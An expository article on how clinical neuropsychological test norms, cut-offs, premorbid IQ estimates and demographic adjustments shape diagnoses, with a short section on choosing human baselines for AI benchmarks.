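# Clinical test norms, race-norming and the choice of human comparison group for AI benchmarks

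## What a test score means and why it needs a comparison group

Clinical neuropsychologists use standardized tests to measure memory, attention, reasoning and language, usually because they suspect that an illness or injury has affected a patient's brain. A patient's raw score means little until the psychologist compares it with norms, the distribution of scores in a defined reference group, such as healthy adults of the patient's age. The choice of group can determine whether a score counts as normal or abnormal. Psychologists have long argued over race norms, which set different expected scores according to the test-taker's recorded race. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) must now make a similar choice about which humans to test when they compare a system's score on a set of tasks with a human score.

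### From raw score to relative standing

A raw score is a direct count or measurement, such as words recalled, puzzles solved or seconds taken. To build norms, a test developer gives the test to a sample of the people it is meant for. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015), examiners usually read the same script and use the same materials in a quiet room. If an examiner adds a hint, the test-taker will look more able compared with the people in the sample, who had no hint. Developers of intelligence tests often match their sample to the census on race and ethnicity, parental education, socioeconomic status and region.

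Two numbers summarize the group. The mean (*M*) is its average score, and the standard deviation (*SD*) measures how widely the scores spread around that average. If the scores follow the familiar bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean. A raw score *x* then converts into a z-score, which counts standard deviations above or below the mean:

*z* = (*x* − *M*) / *SD*

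Many clinicians prefer T-scores, which carry the same information on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10:

*T* = 50 + 10*z*

A percentile expresses the same standing as the percentage of the group that scored lower.

Suppose a patient earns a raw score of 40. Compared with Group A, which has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the patient has a z-score of −1 and a T-score of 40, which is at about the 16th percentile. Compared with Group B, which has a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 8, the same raw score gives a z-score of (40 − 42) / 8, or −0.25, and a T-score of 47.5, which is at about the 40th percentile. A clinic that treats the bottom 16% as abnormal would flag this patient if it used Group A but not if it used Group B.

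*The Montreal Cognitive Assessment at the Framingham Heart Study* (Muller, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides norms for the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a ten-minute screening test scored out of 30. The norms are based on 2,637 American adults who showed no sign of impairment. College graduates under 40 averaged 26.28 (*SD* 2.41), and people in their sixties with a high-school education or less averaged 22.29 (*SD* 3.30). If scores in each group follow a bell curve, a score of 23 is at about the 9th percentile for the young graduates and the 59th percentile for the older group.

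In *Neuropsychological Test Norms for the Assessment of HIV-Associated Neurocognitive Impairment*, Deist, Suliman and colleagues (2023) gave a battery of 17 measures to 500 South African adults without HIV, after screening out people with neurological disease or serious head injury. They graded each T-score from 0 (40 or above) to 5 (below 20), averaged the grades, and classed anyone with an average of 0.5 or more as impaired. Using American norms already adjusted for demographic traits, 62.2% of these healthy people were classed as impaired, compared with 15.0% using norms computed from their own scores. Part of that drop was inevitable, because norms computed from a group's scores will always place most of that group in the normal range. Testing the local norms on a new sample of healthy South Africans would have been more rigorous. But the 62.2% figure doesn't depend on the local norms,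 and it is hard to explain except as a failure of the American ones.

Norms also become outdated as a population's IQ scores rise, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Freedman and Manly, in *Use of Normative Data and Measures of Performance Validity and Symptom Validity*, a paper for the Institute of Medicine, put the rise at about 0.3 points a year. At that rate, someone scored against norms collected twenty years ago will get an IQ about six points higher than current norms would give.

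Percentiles need care when scores bunch up at one end. On one 30-item test of judging line angles, 28% of the normative sample earned 29 or 30, yet the manual labels those scores "superior". The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology consensus conference statement on uniform labeling* (2020) recommends that clinicians using such tests count percentiles directly from the normative sample's scores, without assuming a bell curve, and describe a top score as within normal limits.

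### Cut-offs and the two kinds of error

A cut-off is the score at which a clinician starts to treat a result as abnormal. Statistics alone don't determine where it should be. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* (Pluck, 2023) lists conventional cut-offs at two standard deviations below the mean (about the 2nd percentile), the 5th percentile, the 10th percentile and one standard deviation below the mean (the 16th percentile). It also notes a use of the 40th percentile, which would class two in five healthy people as impaired.

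The lenient cutoffs are even more misleading when a patient takes many tests, as most do. Pluck cites a finding by Binder and colleagues that most healthy people who take 20 or more tests will have at least one abnormal score if the cutoff is one standard deviation below the mean. For 20 independent tests, the share would be about 97%, but in practice it is lower because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Partly for this reason, the Academy's consensus statement says that "scores cannot be 'impaired'; only a function can be impaired." It says clinicians should name the normative group they used and base a finding of impairment on the patient's whole history and daily functioning.

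Some healthy people score lower than some impaired people, so any cut-off misclassifies someone. A false positive is a healthy person classed as impaired, and a false negative is an impaired person classed as healthy. Researchers usually report the rates of correct classification instead. Sensitivity is the share of impaired people correctly identified as impaired, and specificity is the share of healthy people correctly identified as healthy.

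Thomann, Berres and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced diagnostic accuracy for neurocognitive disorders*, measured the trade on the MoCA at a memory clinic in Basel. They compared 159 patients who had a mild neurocognitive disorder with 49 whose full examination found nothing wrong. Their results, restated as errors per hundred people, were:

| Clinician flags a score of | Impaired patients missed | Healthy patients wrongly flagged |
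|---|---|---|
| 25 or lower (the original cut-off) | 14 | 37 |
| 24 or lower | 26 | 26 |
| 23 or lower | 35 | 8 |

Lowering the cutoff by two points prevents false alarms for 29 of every 100 healthy people but misses 21 more of every 100 impaired people. The right-hand column is based on only 49 people, but the team also tested 283 healthy volunteers, and 12% of them scored 23 or lower, which is close to the rate in that column. Thomann and colleagues proposed using two cutoffs, treating 23 or lower as probable disorder and 27 or higher as probable health, and sending everyone in between for further examination. This reduces both errors but leaves some people without an answer from the screening test.

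Dementia is easier to detect than mild disorder. In a review of seven studies, Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, found that the MoCA with the original cut-off detected over 94% of people with dementia but also flagged many people without it. Many healthy people seem to score below the cut-off, since the healthy participants in Muller and colleagues' norms averaged 24.69, which is below it. The evidence that these participants were healthy was fairly thin, as it came largely from a short questionnaire about everyday functioning, and some may have been tired or fasting during the four-to-five-hour examination. But their average age was 54, so undetected illness would have to be very common to explain such a low average score.

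Changing the reference group has the same effect as moving the cut-off. If a clinic sets its cut-off at one standard deviation below the mean, that is a raw score of 40 using Group A's norms and 34 using Group B's. Choosing Group B produces more false negatives and fewer false positives, whether or not that was intended.

Whether a false positive or a false negative does more harm depends on the setting. The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology's *Position Statement on Use of Race as a Factor in Neuropsychological Test* gives examples from schools, clinics and courts. At school, a false positive may stigmatize a child, while a false negative may deny the child support. In a clinic, a false positive can lead to needless treatment, and a false negative can delay treatment that might have cured the patient. In court, a false positive can inflate a damages award or excuse a defendant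 who was responsible, and a false negative can deprive an injured plaintiff of redress. The Academy leaves it to clinicians to weigh these harms.

### Ranks and standards

Every judgment so far has been norm-referenced, meaning that it compares one test-taker with others. Examples include a pupil's class rank and a 60th-percentile score on a college admissions test. A criterion-referenced judgment compares a person's performance with a fixed standard of what they must be able to do. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of a driving test, which candidates pass or fail without learning how they compared with other drivers in the state.

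The psychologist Robert Glaser proposed the term "criterion-referenced measurement" in 1963, with classrooms in mind. *Criterion Referenced Measurement Half a Century Wasted*, an article from the American educators' association ASCD, explains that ranking pupils becomes pointless when teaching works so well that nearly all of them approach a perfect score. If a class has spent the year on 250 hard words, the teacher wants to know how many of them a pupil can spell. A pupil's rank would not show this, and it would stay the same if every pupil improved by the same amount.

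A fixed cut-off is not always a criterion in this sense. The MoCA's developers derived its original cut-off from the scores of healthy and impaired people, so anything unusual about those people affected where it was set. Even a true criterion requires someone to decide what score is good enough, and that person will probably have some competent performer in mind.

### Impairment, decline and fitness for a task

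Clinicians can use the same score to answer at least three questions: whether a person is impaired, whether the person has declined, and whether the person can do a particular job. Freedman and Manly argue that the purpose of testing should determine the reference group. Most disputes over norms are easier to follow once it is clear which question the test is meant to answer.

The Academy's consensus definition of impairment is abnormal capacity, whether from the loss of a skill or from atypical development, so the natural comparison is with healthy people. Decline is measured against the person's own earlier ability. Freedman and Manly treat the two as a single diagnostic purpose, with the patient's former ability as the standard for both, but a person can have one without the other. An adult with a lifelong intellectual disability is impaired but may not have declined. Pluck observes that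 a person can also decline seriously and still be above average. A fall from a T-score of 70 to 60, for example, is a drop from the 98th percentile to the 84th, and the lower score would still look normal in a comparison with healthy people in general. Clinicians rarely have scores from before the illness, so they must estimate the earlier level, and that need is much of the case for adjusting norms to a patient's background.

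Judging fitness for a task is different, because the task requires the same ability whatever a person's background. Driving a delivery van, for example, takes as much attention at 75 as at 30. Freedman and Manly hold that fitness should be judged against people who currently perform the task without difficulty, with no adjustment for age, education or anything else.

The main evidence comes from Silverberg and Millis's *Impairment versus deficiency in neuropsychological assessment* (2009), a study of people with traumatic brain injury. They scored each person against demographically adjusted norms and again against healthy adults in general, which they called an absolute score. Freedman and Manly report that absolute scores classified employment status correctly in 75.8% of cases and adjusted scores in 63.6%; for employability, the figures were 63.5% and 54.8%. They also cite two studies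 in which unadjusted scores predicted better, one of daily activities in Parkinson's disease and one of driving in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. This is decent support for dropping the adjustments, but weaker support for Freedman and Manly's full recommendation, because Silverberg and Millis's comparison group was healthy adults in general, not people doing the job in question.

### AI benchmarks and human baselines

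An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A result such as 70% of tasks solved is a raw score. A human baseline is the performance of people on the same benchmark, and it serves the same purpose as norms in a clinic. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would have a large sample of people attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the system, then report the percentage of them that the system outperforms. That figure is a percentile, and it depends on the sample just as a patient's does. Burnell and colleagues would recruit adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used skilled professionals and *TasteVal* (2026) used the best attempt on each task by recruited experts. A system could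 outscore nearly all the adults in a general sample and still score below the best of a few specialists, so a claim of "human-level" performance needs to specify the comparison group. Freedman and Manly require that, when norms are used to describe a person's standing in a population, the person belong to that population. Unlike a patient, an AI system cannot meet this requirement, because it belongs to none of the human comparison groups.

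## Estimating a patient's ability before illness

Ordinary norms can miss a decline in a patient who started well above average, and clinicians rarely have earlier scores for comparison. In *Estimating premorbid IQ from demographic variables*, Crawford, Millar and Milne (2001) argue that clinicians therefore need a standard of comparison fitted to the individual.

A premorbid estimate is a prediction of the patient's IQ before the illness, based on facts or skills that the illness should not have changed. The clinician compares it with the patient's current IQ, usually measured on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS). WAIS scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The prediction relies on data from healthy people, so in effect it narrows the reference group from healthy adults in general to those who resemble the patient in reading, schooling or work.

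### Reading irregular words aloud

The most common method is a reading test. In the National Adult Reading Test (NART), which Nelson and O'Connell introduced in Britain in 1978, the patient reads aloud 50 words that break the usual rules of English spelling, from easiest to hardest, and the examiner counts the mistakes. *Irregular word reading as a marker of semantic decline in Alzheimer's disease* (Marier, Dadar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "pint", which a reader who didn't know the word would rhyme with "mint". The Test of Premorbid Functioning (TOPF), a newer American test, works the same way with 70 words, from "eye" to "ceilidh".

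One reason to use these tests is that healthy people who can read more of the rare words tend to have higher IQs. Adults have also practiced reading so much that the skill often outlasts memory and reasoning. Nobody can work out how to pronounce an irregular word from its letters, so the patient must recall knowledge acquired years ago, which takes little effort.

A formula then converts mistakes into IQ. *The deleterious effect of WHO grade II diffuse glioma on socioeconomic status*, a study of people with a type of brain tumor, uses one that comes from a British sample and predicts scores on the WAIS-IV, the 2008 edition of the scale:

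Predicted IQ = 126.41 − 0.975 × (number of errors)

Each mispronounced word lowers the estimated IQ by about one point. The estimate is 126 for someone who reads every word correctly and about 78 for someone who gets every word wrong, so the formula can't give a result outside that range, whatever the patient's earlier ability.

The best check on such an estimate is a real score from decades before. *Two Cheers for the Cognitive Irregulars* reports that NART scores at age 77 correlated 0.72 with the same people's scores on an intelligence test at age 11. Squaring that correlation shows that the NART accounts for about 52% of the variance in the childhood scores. *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age* puts the correlation for tests of this kind between 0.6 and 0.7, in people with and without dementia. These correlations are impressive over so many years, but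 they are weaker support for using the tests in dementia than they appear. If the disease made every patient read five fewer words correctly, the correlation would not change, but every estimate would be about five points too low.

### Equations from age, schooling and work

A second approach ignores what the patient can do now. Barona, Reynolds and Chastain published a widely used American equation of this kind in 1984. Crawford and Allan published a British one in 1997, based on 200 healthy adults who matched the population in age, sex and social class:

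Predicted IQ = 87.14 − 5.21 × (class) + 1.78 × (years of education) + 0.18 × (age)

Class is based on occupation and runs from 1 (professional) to 5 (unskilled). The equation predicts 114 for a 50-year-old in class 2 with 16 years of education, and 95 for a 50-year-old in class 4 with 11 years.

The equation includes age, even though test publishers already correct IQ scores for it, because older people had fewer chances to stay in education. Leaving school at 15 is therefore weaker evidence of low ability in a 75-year-old than in a 25-year-old. If the two have the same schooling and class, the 75-year-old's predicted IQ is nine points higher.

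Crawford and Allan's three demographic variables explained 53% of the variance in IQ. A reading test can explain more. In one British sample, Crawford and colleagues report 66% for the NART and 50% for demographic variables. But illness cannot change a patient's past schooling, and a clinician can use a demographic equation with patients who can't take a reading test because of dyslexia or slurred speech.

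Many clinicians estimate a patient's earlier ability in their heads. To test these estimates, Crawford and colleagues gave the WAIS to 60 healthy adults, then told eight experienced clinical psychologists each person's age, sex, education and occupation and asked them to estimate the person's IQ. The equation's estimates correlated 0.76 with the actual scores, while the clinicians' correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.70. The equation's average estimate was 102.5, and the actual average was 102.8. Seven of the eight clinicians guessed too high on average, one of them by 7.5 points.

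All eight also tended to give older people lower estimates, although age was unrelated to IQ in this group. They may have exaggerated the effects of normal aging, or forgotten how scarce education was when older people were young. Crawford and colleagues recommend starting from the equation's estimate and adjusting it using information from the interview.

Crawford had helped devise the equation, so an outside check is useful. Lindsay (2005), in *Clinician Judgement of Intellectual Function*, compared 30 clinicians with several formulas and found Crawford's no more accurate than the clinicians. The clinicians estimated the IQ of only 15 people, however, too few to reveal a modest difference. Two North American formulas, Barona's and the Oklahoma Premorbid Intelligence Estimate, were more accurate than the clinicians, but the Oklahoma formula had an advantage because it includes parts of the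 IQ test it predicts. Lindsay also found that experienced clinicians were no more accurate than novices, that clinicians' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and that they overestimated how closely education tracks IQ.

### Combined estimates and best performance

Adding background facts to a reading score usually improves the prediction of IQ a little. Lichtwark (2011), in *Estimating Premorbid IQ in New Zealand*, cites British work from 1989 in which adding age, sex, education and occupation raised the variance explained from 66% to 73%. Among 111 healthy Australians, reading errors alone explained 39.1% of the variance in IQ, and adding age, sex and education raised this to 46.6%. In Lichtwark's own sample of 80 healthy New Zealanders, the National Adult Reading Test (NART) explained 27.8% alone and 32.1% when combined with education.

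Some of the difference between countries probably reflects who volunteered. The Australians were mostly young and averaged 15 years of education, so their IQs varied less than the population's, and any predictor had less variance to explain. But this can't account for the whole difference. The TOPF explained only 25.1% of the variance in the same Australians' IQs, even though its publisher had developed its norms alongside the WAIS-IV.

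All these figures come from healthy people, because a patient's IQ before illness can no longer be measured. When researchers applied four estimates to 22 Australians with traumatic brain injuries, whose current IQs averaged 82, the average predictions ranged from about 86 to 92. The implied loss ranged from 4 to 10 points, and the data could not establish which estimate was right.

The neuropsychologist Muriel Lezak proposed a different approach, the best-performance method. The clinician finds the patient's highest level of performance on any test, in past achievements or in everyday behavior, and takes it as the patient's general level before illness. The reasoning is that illness can lower a score but is very unlikely to raise one, so the best score shows what the patient could once do. Price (2026), in *Assessing Estimated Premorbid IQ in Dementia in the UAE*, values the method because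 it needs no reading test or equation, though it too will underestimate earlier ability once dementia has lowered every score.

Healthy people score unevenly across tests, so their best score overstates their general ability. In a British sample of 92 healthy adults, the average IQ was 108.5, but each person's highest score on the WAIS-IV's four main indexes (verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed) averaged 117.9, and each person's lowest averaged 95.3. A clinician who used the highest index as the baseline would overestimate the typical healthy person's IQ by about nine points and infer a decline that never happened. The error grows as a patient takes more tests, because each one is another chance for an unusually high score, just as a long battery nearly always produces at least one low score.

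### How large a shortfall matters

A prediction is of little use without some idea of its error. The standard error of estimate (*SEE*) is the typical distance between predicted and actual scores:

*SEE* = *SD* × √(1 − *R*²)

Here *R*² is the share of variance explained. For the Australian equation with reading, age, sex and education, *R*² is 0.466. With a standard deviation of 15, the standard error is 15 × √0.534, or about 11 points. Guessing 100 for every patient would give a typical error of 15 points, so the equation removes only about a quarter of the error.

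Suppose the equation predicts an IQ of 112 and the patient scores 95. That score is within the normal range for the general population, a third of a standard deviation below the mean and near the 37th percentile. But it is 17 points below the prediction, which is about 1.55 times the standard error of 11 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, only about 6% of healthy people score that far below their prediction.

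The 6% is a false positive rate, so it doesn't mean the patient has a 94% chance of having declined. That chance also depends on how common decline is among the people the clinic sees. Whether the result counts as abnormal depends on the clinician's cut-off. A clinician who uses the lowest 16% would flag this patient, but one who uses the lowest 5% would not, because that cut-off requires a shortfall of just over 18 points.

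The 11-point error may also be too large. It comes from applying the Australian result to a population with a standard deviation of 15, but the Australians' own IQs were less spread out, and the standard error in that sample was 8.5 points. With that standard error, the same shortfall is two standard errors, which only about 2% of healthy people would show, so the patient would fall below even the 5% cut-off. Clinicians who report a shortfall ought to say which standard error they used.

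### Regression to the mean

Regression estimates are less extreme than actual scores because, when the predictors explain only part of the variance, the safest guess about anyone is closer to the average. Among the 60 people in the study by Crawford and colleagues, actual IQs ranged from 71 to 140, but the equation's estimates ranged only from 82 to 126.

On average, a healthy person's predicted IQ is only *R*² times as far from the mean as their actual IQ. With an *R*² of 0.466 and a mean of 100, healthy people with an IQ of 130 have an average predicted IQ of 114, and those with an IQ of 70 have an average predicted IQ of 86. A typical person in the first group could lose 16 points and still match the prediction, while a typical person in the second would score 16 points below it without having lost any. So the method tends to produce false negatives among the most able and false positives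 among the least able.

Basso, Bornstein and colleagues (2000), in *Limited Accuracy of Premorbid Intelligence Estimators*, tested several published formulas on 150 healthy adults. Formulas based only on demographics, such as Barona's, gave the most distorted estimates and did poorly for people well above or below average. Formulas that also used current test scores were somewhat more accurate, but still relatively weak.

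Reading tests have the same fault. When Lichtwark applied the British NART formula to healthy New Zealanders, it put 27 of the 37 people with average IQs (90 to 109) in the correct band, but only 4 of the 14 with IQs between 120 and 129. New formulas fitted to these New Zealanders barely helped. Better fitting can't remove this bias, because people for whom a well-fitted equation predicts 112 do average 112. The bias appears only when one sorts people by their true ability, which nobody knows for a patient. A clinician can look for outside evidence, such as school records or a demanding career, that the patient was far from average.

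### Where the estimates break down

A predicted IQ is a poor guide to some of the abilities that clinicians most want to check. *Estimating verbal fluency and naming ability from the test of premorbid functioning* (Jenkinson, Muncer and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in 119 healthy British adults, TOPF scores and demographic facts explained 41% of the variance in naming ability, 28% in listing animals and 19% in listing words that begin with a given letter. At 19%, the standard error on an IQ-type scale is 13.5 points, hardly better than guessing the average for everyone. In the Australian sample, reading errors explained 4.8% of the variance in processing speed, which brain injury often reduces.

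Disease can also impair reading. Marier and colleagues compared scores on an American version of the NART across 2,012 older adults. On average, people with Alzheimer's disease read 7.4 fewer words correctly than healthy people, and people with mild cognitive impairment, often an earlier stage, read three or four fewer. If each word is worth about one IQ point, as in the British formula, the test would underestimate a typical Alzheimer's patient's earlier IQ by about seven points and so understate the decline. Because the study compared different people at one time, some of that gap might predate the disease. But the differences remained after adjustment for age, sex and education, and studies that followed patients over several years have also found that reading declines.

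*Estimating premorbid intelligence in people living with dementia* (Overman, Leeworthy and Welsh, 2021) reviewed 13 studies and reached a more favorable conclusion about mild dementia, finding that patients read about as well as healthy people in English, Portuguese, Swedish and Japanese. In moderate dementia, most verbal tests showed clear losses. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since many older studies had fewer than 50 Alzheimer's patients and could easily have missed a gap of three or four words. *Estimating Premorbid Ability in Rehabilitation Patients Using the Test of Premorbid Functioning* (2021) found close agreement between the TOPF and another word-reading test in 145 patients, but this doesn't show that illness left reading intact, because two tests of the same skill would agree just as well if illness had lowered both scores.

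Poor schooling leads to a different kind of underestimate. Crawford and colleagues advise clinicians to ask whether hardship kept a patient from the education or work they could have managed, because an equation gives a lower estimate for someone without qualifications. A slowly developing illness can have the same effect if it held the person back for years before the diagnosis. The effect of a bad school is harder to detect, because an equation counts twelve years there the same as twelve in a good one, and a pupil who never met the rare words on a reading test will do badly on that too. The TOPF's developers at least recognized the problem by adding questions about the quality of primary schooling.

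Reading tests make little sense in a language the patient learned late. *Task demands shape network interactions during reading and visual form processing* discarded the TOPF scores of three patients because English was not their first language. Translating the tests is often impossible too. Price points out that Arabic spelling is highly regular and that the spoken language varies so much by region that no single pronunciation is correct. Some languages allow a substitute. In a Spanish test described in *Correlation between intelligence, level of formal education, and nerve transfers*, patients read words printed without their accent marks and must stress them correctly. For the United Arab Emirates, Price suggests comparing a verbal test, a nonverbal test, a demographic equation and the patient's best performance. That is sensible where nothing better exists, but the available equations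 come from Britain and the United States, where education and occupation may relate to IQ differently. Averaging several estimates also won't cancel an error they share.

Formulas also go out of date. Because of the Flynn effect, the original NART formula may overestimate WAIS-IV scores by about eight points, enough to make a healthy person appear to have declined.

Accents and familiar words differ even between English-speaking countries. In New Zealand, researchers have asked whether British and American reading tests are fair to Māori, the country's indigenous people. Lichtwark describes a 2008 study by Barker-Collo and colleagues in which NART scores correlated 0.70 with IQ among Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent) but did not correlate significantly with IQ among the 14 Māori participants. Scores on a test that asked people to pick the real word in each pair did correlate with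 IQ in the Māori group, which suggests that pronunciation was part of the problem.

In Lichtwark's own sample, 16 Māori and 64 Pākehā participants had the same average IQ, 109, but the median TOPF estimate was 102 for the Māori participants and 110 for the Pākehā participants. On a New Zealand version of the NART, which includes local words such as "whenua" (land), the medians were 108 and 110. If the TOPF gap were real, a Māori patient would have to lose about seven points before falling to the predicted score. But the difference was not statistically significant, and a larger 2011 study by Barker-Collo and colleagues suggested the opposite error. Its 21 Māori and 91 Pākehā participants had similar NART scores but average IQs of 101 and 117, so a shared formula would have made healthy Māori participants look impaired. With so few Māori participants in each study, the direction of the error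 remains uncertain. Barker-Collo's team later published a formula that includes a term for ethnicity, as some American equations do for race.

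## Adjusting norms for age, education and other traits

A premorbid estimate predicts a patient's general ability. Clinicians apply the same idea to single tests of memory, attention or language when they compare a patient with healthy people of similar age and schooling. This demographic adjustment is meant to stop clinicians from mistaking old age or a short education for illness. Piccininni, Rohmann and colleagues (2022) note in *Should Cognitive Screening Tests Be Corrected for Age and Education?* that clinicians traditionally adjust almost every test for cognitive impairment this way. It is much less certain whether the adjustment helps them detect dementia.

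### Who goes into the sample

Researchers build adjusted norms from a sample of people they presume healthy. For *Generating fair, reliable, and accurate neuropsychological test norms for people with HIV* (2024), Gouse, Thomas and colleagues recruited 114 HIV-negative adults from Khayelitsha, a poor district of Cape Town, and balanced the sample by sex, age and education. They excluded anyone with diabetes, a serious head injury, a psychiatric or neurological disorder, marked depression or a drinking problem, and anyone who failed a urine test for drugs.

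Looser rules for who is included in the comparison group produce more lenient norms. In *The Influence of Age, Gender and Education on Neuropsychological Test Scores*, Scheffels, Ballasch and colleagues (2023) based their norms on 1,603 patients of a neurology department in Cologne. All had come because someone suspected a cognitive problem, and all had passed a short dementia screen, but some had Parkinson's disease, epilepsy or multiple sclerosis. A patient who scores badly even compared with this group probably has a cognitive problem. Lenient norms also produce more false negatives, which Scheffels and colleagues would catch by testing borderline patients further.

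Even a careful interview can miss early Alzheimer's disease, in which the protein amyloid builds up in the brain before symptoms appear. Rubio-Guerra, Sala and colleagues (2025), in *Amyloid-negative neuropsychological norms*, tested norms drawn from 774 healthy Spanish adults whose spinal fluid showed no sign of amyloid. The new norms classed 19% of the people who were normal under older Spanish norms as mildly impaired. Of those reclassified, 48% had amyloid, compared with 22% of the people who were normal under both sets, so the new norms probably detected some early disease. The new norms also used a more flexible statistical model, so the screening for amyloid may explain only part of the difference.

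Screening can also exclude too many people. For *Population Normative Data for Commonly Used Neuropsychological Measures in Older Nigerian Adults*, Zaman, Mena and colleagues (2025) accepted only people who scored at least 7 on a brief cognitive test. This cutoff excludes people with undiagnosed dementia, but also healthy people who do poorly on such tests, and leaving out these healthy low scorers raises the norms.

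### From tables to equations

The simplest adjusted norms are tables. Scheffels and colleagues divided their patients by age band, by education (under 12 years, or 12 and over) and, for some tests, by gender. Some cells held very few people. Only ten women aged 18 to 29 with less than 12 years of education took the test of listing words by first letter. They averaged 34.8 words with a standard deviation of 8.2, so the standard error of the average is 8.2 / √10, or 2.6 words. The true average for such women could easily be five words higher or lower.

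This kind of noise leads to odd results at the borders between cells. On the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), another 30-point screening test, a score of 25 put better-educated people in their sixties at the 5th percentile and those in their seventies at the 4th. The difference is tiny, but scores generally fall with age, so the same score should not rank lower in the older group.

Each added trait multiplies the number of cells in a table of norms. Four age bands, three levels of education and two sexes make 24 cells, so Gouse and colleagues' 114 adults would have averaged fewer than five per cell. They instead used regression, which fits one equation to the whole sample and predicts a healthy person's score from all the traits together. They cite a finding that tables need 2.5 to 5.5 times as many people for the same precision. This advantage of regression depends on the equation having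 the right form. For example, if schooling affects scores more at 80 than at 40, an equation that adds the same amount per year of school at every age will be wrong for both groups.

The gap between a person's actual score and the predicted one is the residual. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the residuals in the healthy sample gives a z-score, and from that a T-score:

*T* = 50 + 10 × (observed score − predicted score) / (standard deviation of the residuals)

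Wischmann, Logroscino and colleagues (2024), in *Consequences of age and education correction of cognitive screening tests*, use an equation for the MoCA that comes from healthy adults in northern Italy:

Predicted score = 24.17 − 0.000008 × (age³ − 297,697) + 3.331 × (ln(years of education) − 2.326)

The equation cubes age, so the predicted score falls faster late in life. It also takes the natural logarithm (ln) of years of schooling, so early years raise the predicted score more than later ones. Going from 5 years to 8 adds 1.6 points, while going from 13 to 17 adds only 0.9. The standard deviation of the residuals is 2.9 points.

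Suppose two 72-year-olds both score 21 on the MoCA. One had 5 years of schooling and the other had 17, so the equation predicts scores of 21.2 and 25.3. The first patient's score is almost exactly as predicted, which gives a T-score of about 49. The second patient's is 4.3 points lower than predicted, which gives a T-score of about 35, near the 7th percentile. A clinician who treats T-scores below 40 as abnormal would flag only the second patient, while one who used the MoCA's original cut-off of 25 would flag both.

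The best-known American norms of this type are the Heaton norms. The neuropsychologist Robert Heaton, with Grant and Matthews, published them in 1991 for an expanded Halstead-Reitan battery, a long series of tests for the effects of brain damage. A 2004 revision also adjusted for race. *Effects of HIV on executive function and verbal fluency in Cameroon* (2018) describes a later form of the method, which Heaton helped to develop. Researchers first convert raw scores, according to their rank in the sample, into scaled scores with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. This puts seconds, errors and words on one scale and reduces the influence of a few extremely slow times. They then fit a curve that predicts the scaled score from age, gender and education, using the data to determine how sharply it bends. Finally, they convert the residuals to T-scores and count 40 or above as unimpaired.

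Which traits the norms adjust for affects who receives a diagnosis. Woods, Baldo and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Test‐Scoring Models on MCI Diagnosis*, point out that norms adjusted for age alone identify different patients than norms adjusted for age, education and gender.

### The case for adjustment

Supporters of adjustment want the same share of healthy people to fall below the cut-off in every subgroup (about 16% if the cut-off is one standard deviation below the mean). A healthy person with 5 years of schooling would then be no more likely to get a false positive than one with 17.

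When Gouse and colleagues compared their healthy adults with the group's unadjusted average, the 16 who counted as impaired were older than the rest (a median age of 44 against 33) and had less schooling (9 years against 11). With norms adjusted for age, education and sex, 18 counted as impaired, and they did not differ significantly from the others in any of the three.

American publishers' norms did even worse, much as they had for Deist and colleagues, and at first classed almost everyone as impaired. The team therefore reset the cut-offs so that each set of norms classed roughly 15% of the healthy adults as impaired, then scored 102 people with HIV from the same community. The adjusted local norms classed 43.1% of them as impaired, compared with 22.5% for the American norms and 19.6% for the unadjusted local averages.

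Gouse and colleagues conclude that the adjusted norms are more sensitive to real impairment. They may be right, but a higher rate is not necessarily more accurate, and they had no brain scans, clinicians' ratings or records of later decline to show who was really impaired. They cite a meta-analysis that put the prevalence of such impairment at about 45%, but estimates from individual studies ranged from about 5% to 80%. They also acknowledge that adjusting for education could over-correct, because educated people often have better health care and lower rates of brain disease.

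The traits that need adjustment vary by country and by test. Zaman and colleagues studied 226 older Nigerians from Ibadan, Lagos and Zaria, who averaged 8.9 years of education and 27% of whom could not read. Education most often predicted scores, but literacy had a separate effect on three tests. Norms from a country where nearly everyone reads cannot be used to correct for literacy. Age, sex, education and literacy together explained 32% of the variance on a test of verbal fluency but only 5% on one part of a test of copying patterns with sticks.

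Adjustment also can't fix norms that come from the wrong population. Lee, Hantke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative data and change scores on the CERAD Word List*, studied a test in which people learn ten words over three trials and recall them a few minutes later. They applied Norwegian norms, already adjusted for age, education and sex, to 890 older adults in Oregon whom specialists had judged healthy at two visits about a year apart. Only 10.8% scored at least one standard deviation below the norm for total recall, and 6.9% for delayed recall, when about 16% would have if the norms had fit. The norms were too lenient to be much use in a clinic, since patients with mild cognitive impairment averaged just 0.12 standard deviations below the norm on delayed recall.

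Lee and colleagues then wrote their own equations, which put 16.4% and 15.4% of the healthy group below the cutoff. Some of that fit was inevitable, as with Deist and colleagues' local norms, because they derived the equations from the same 890 people. People who stayed healthy through two full assessments may also be healthier than older Americans in general, which would make the new norms somewhat too strict for ordinary patients.

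*Regression-based normative data for the D-KEFS Color-Word Interference Test in Norwegian adults* (2023) found a similar error in the opposite direction. On this test of attention and self-control, 1,011 healthy Norwegians had average T-scores of up to 54.4 under American norms, when the average should have been 50. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, if each country's norms are too lenient for the other, the cause is more likely to be who volunteered and when researchers tested them than Americans having a better memory for words.

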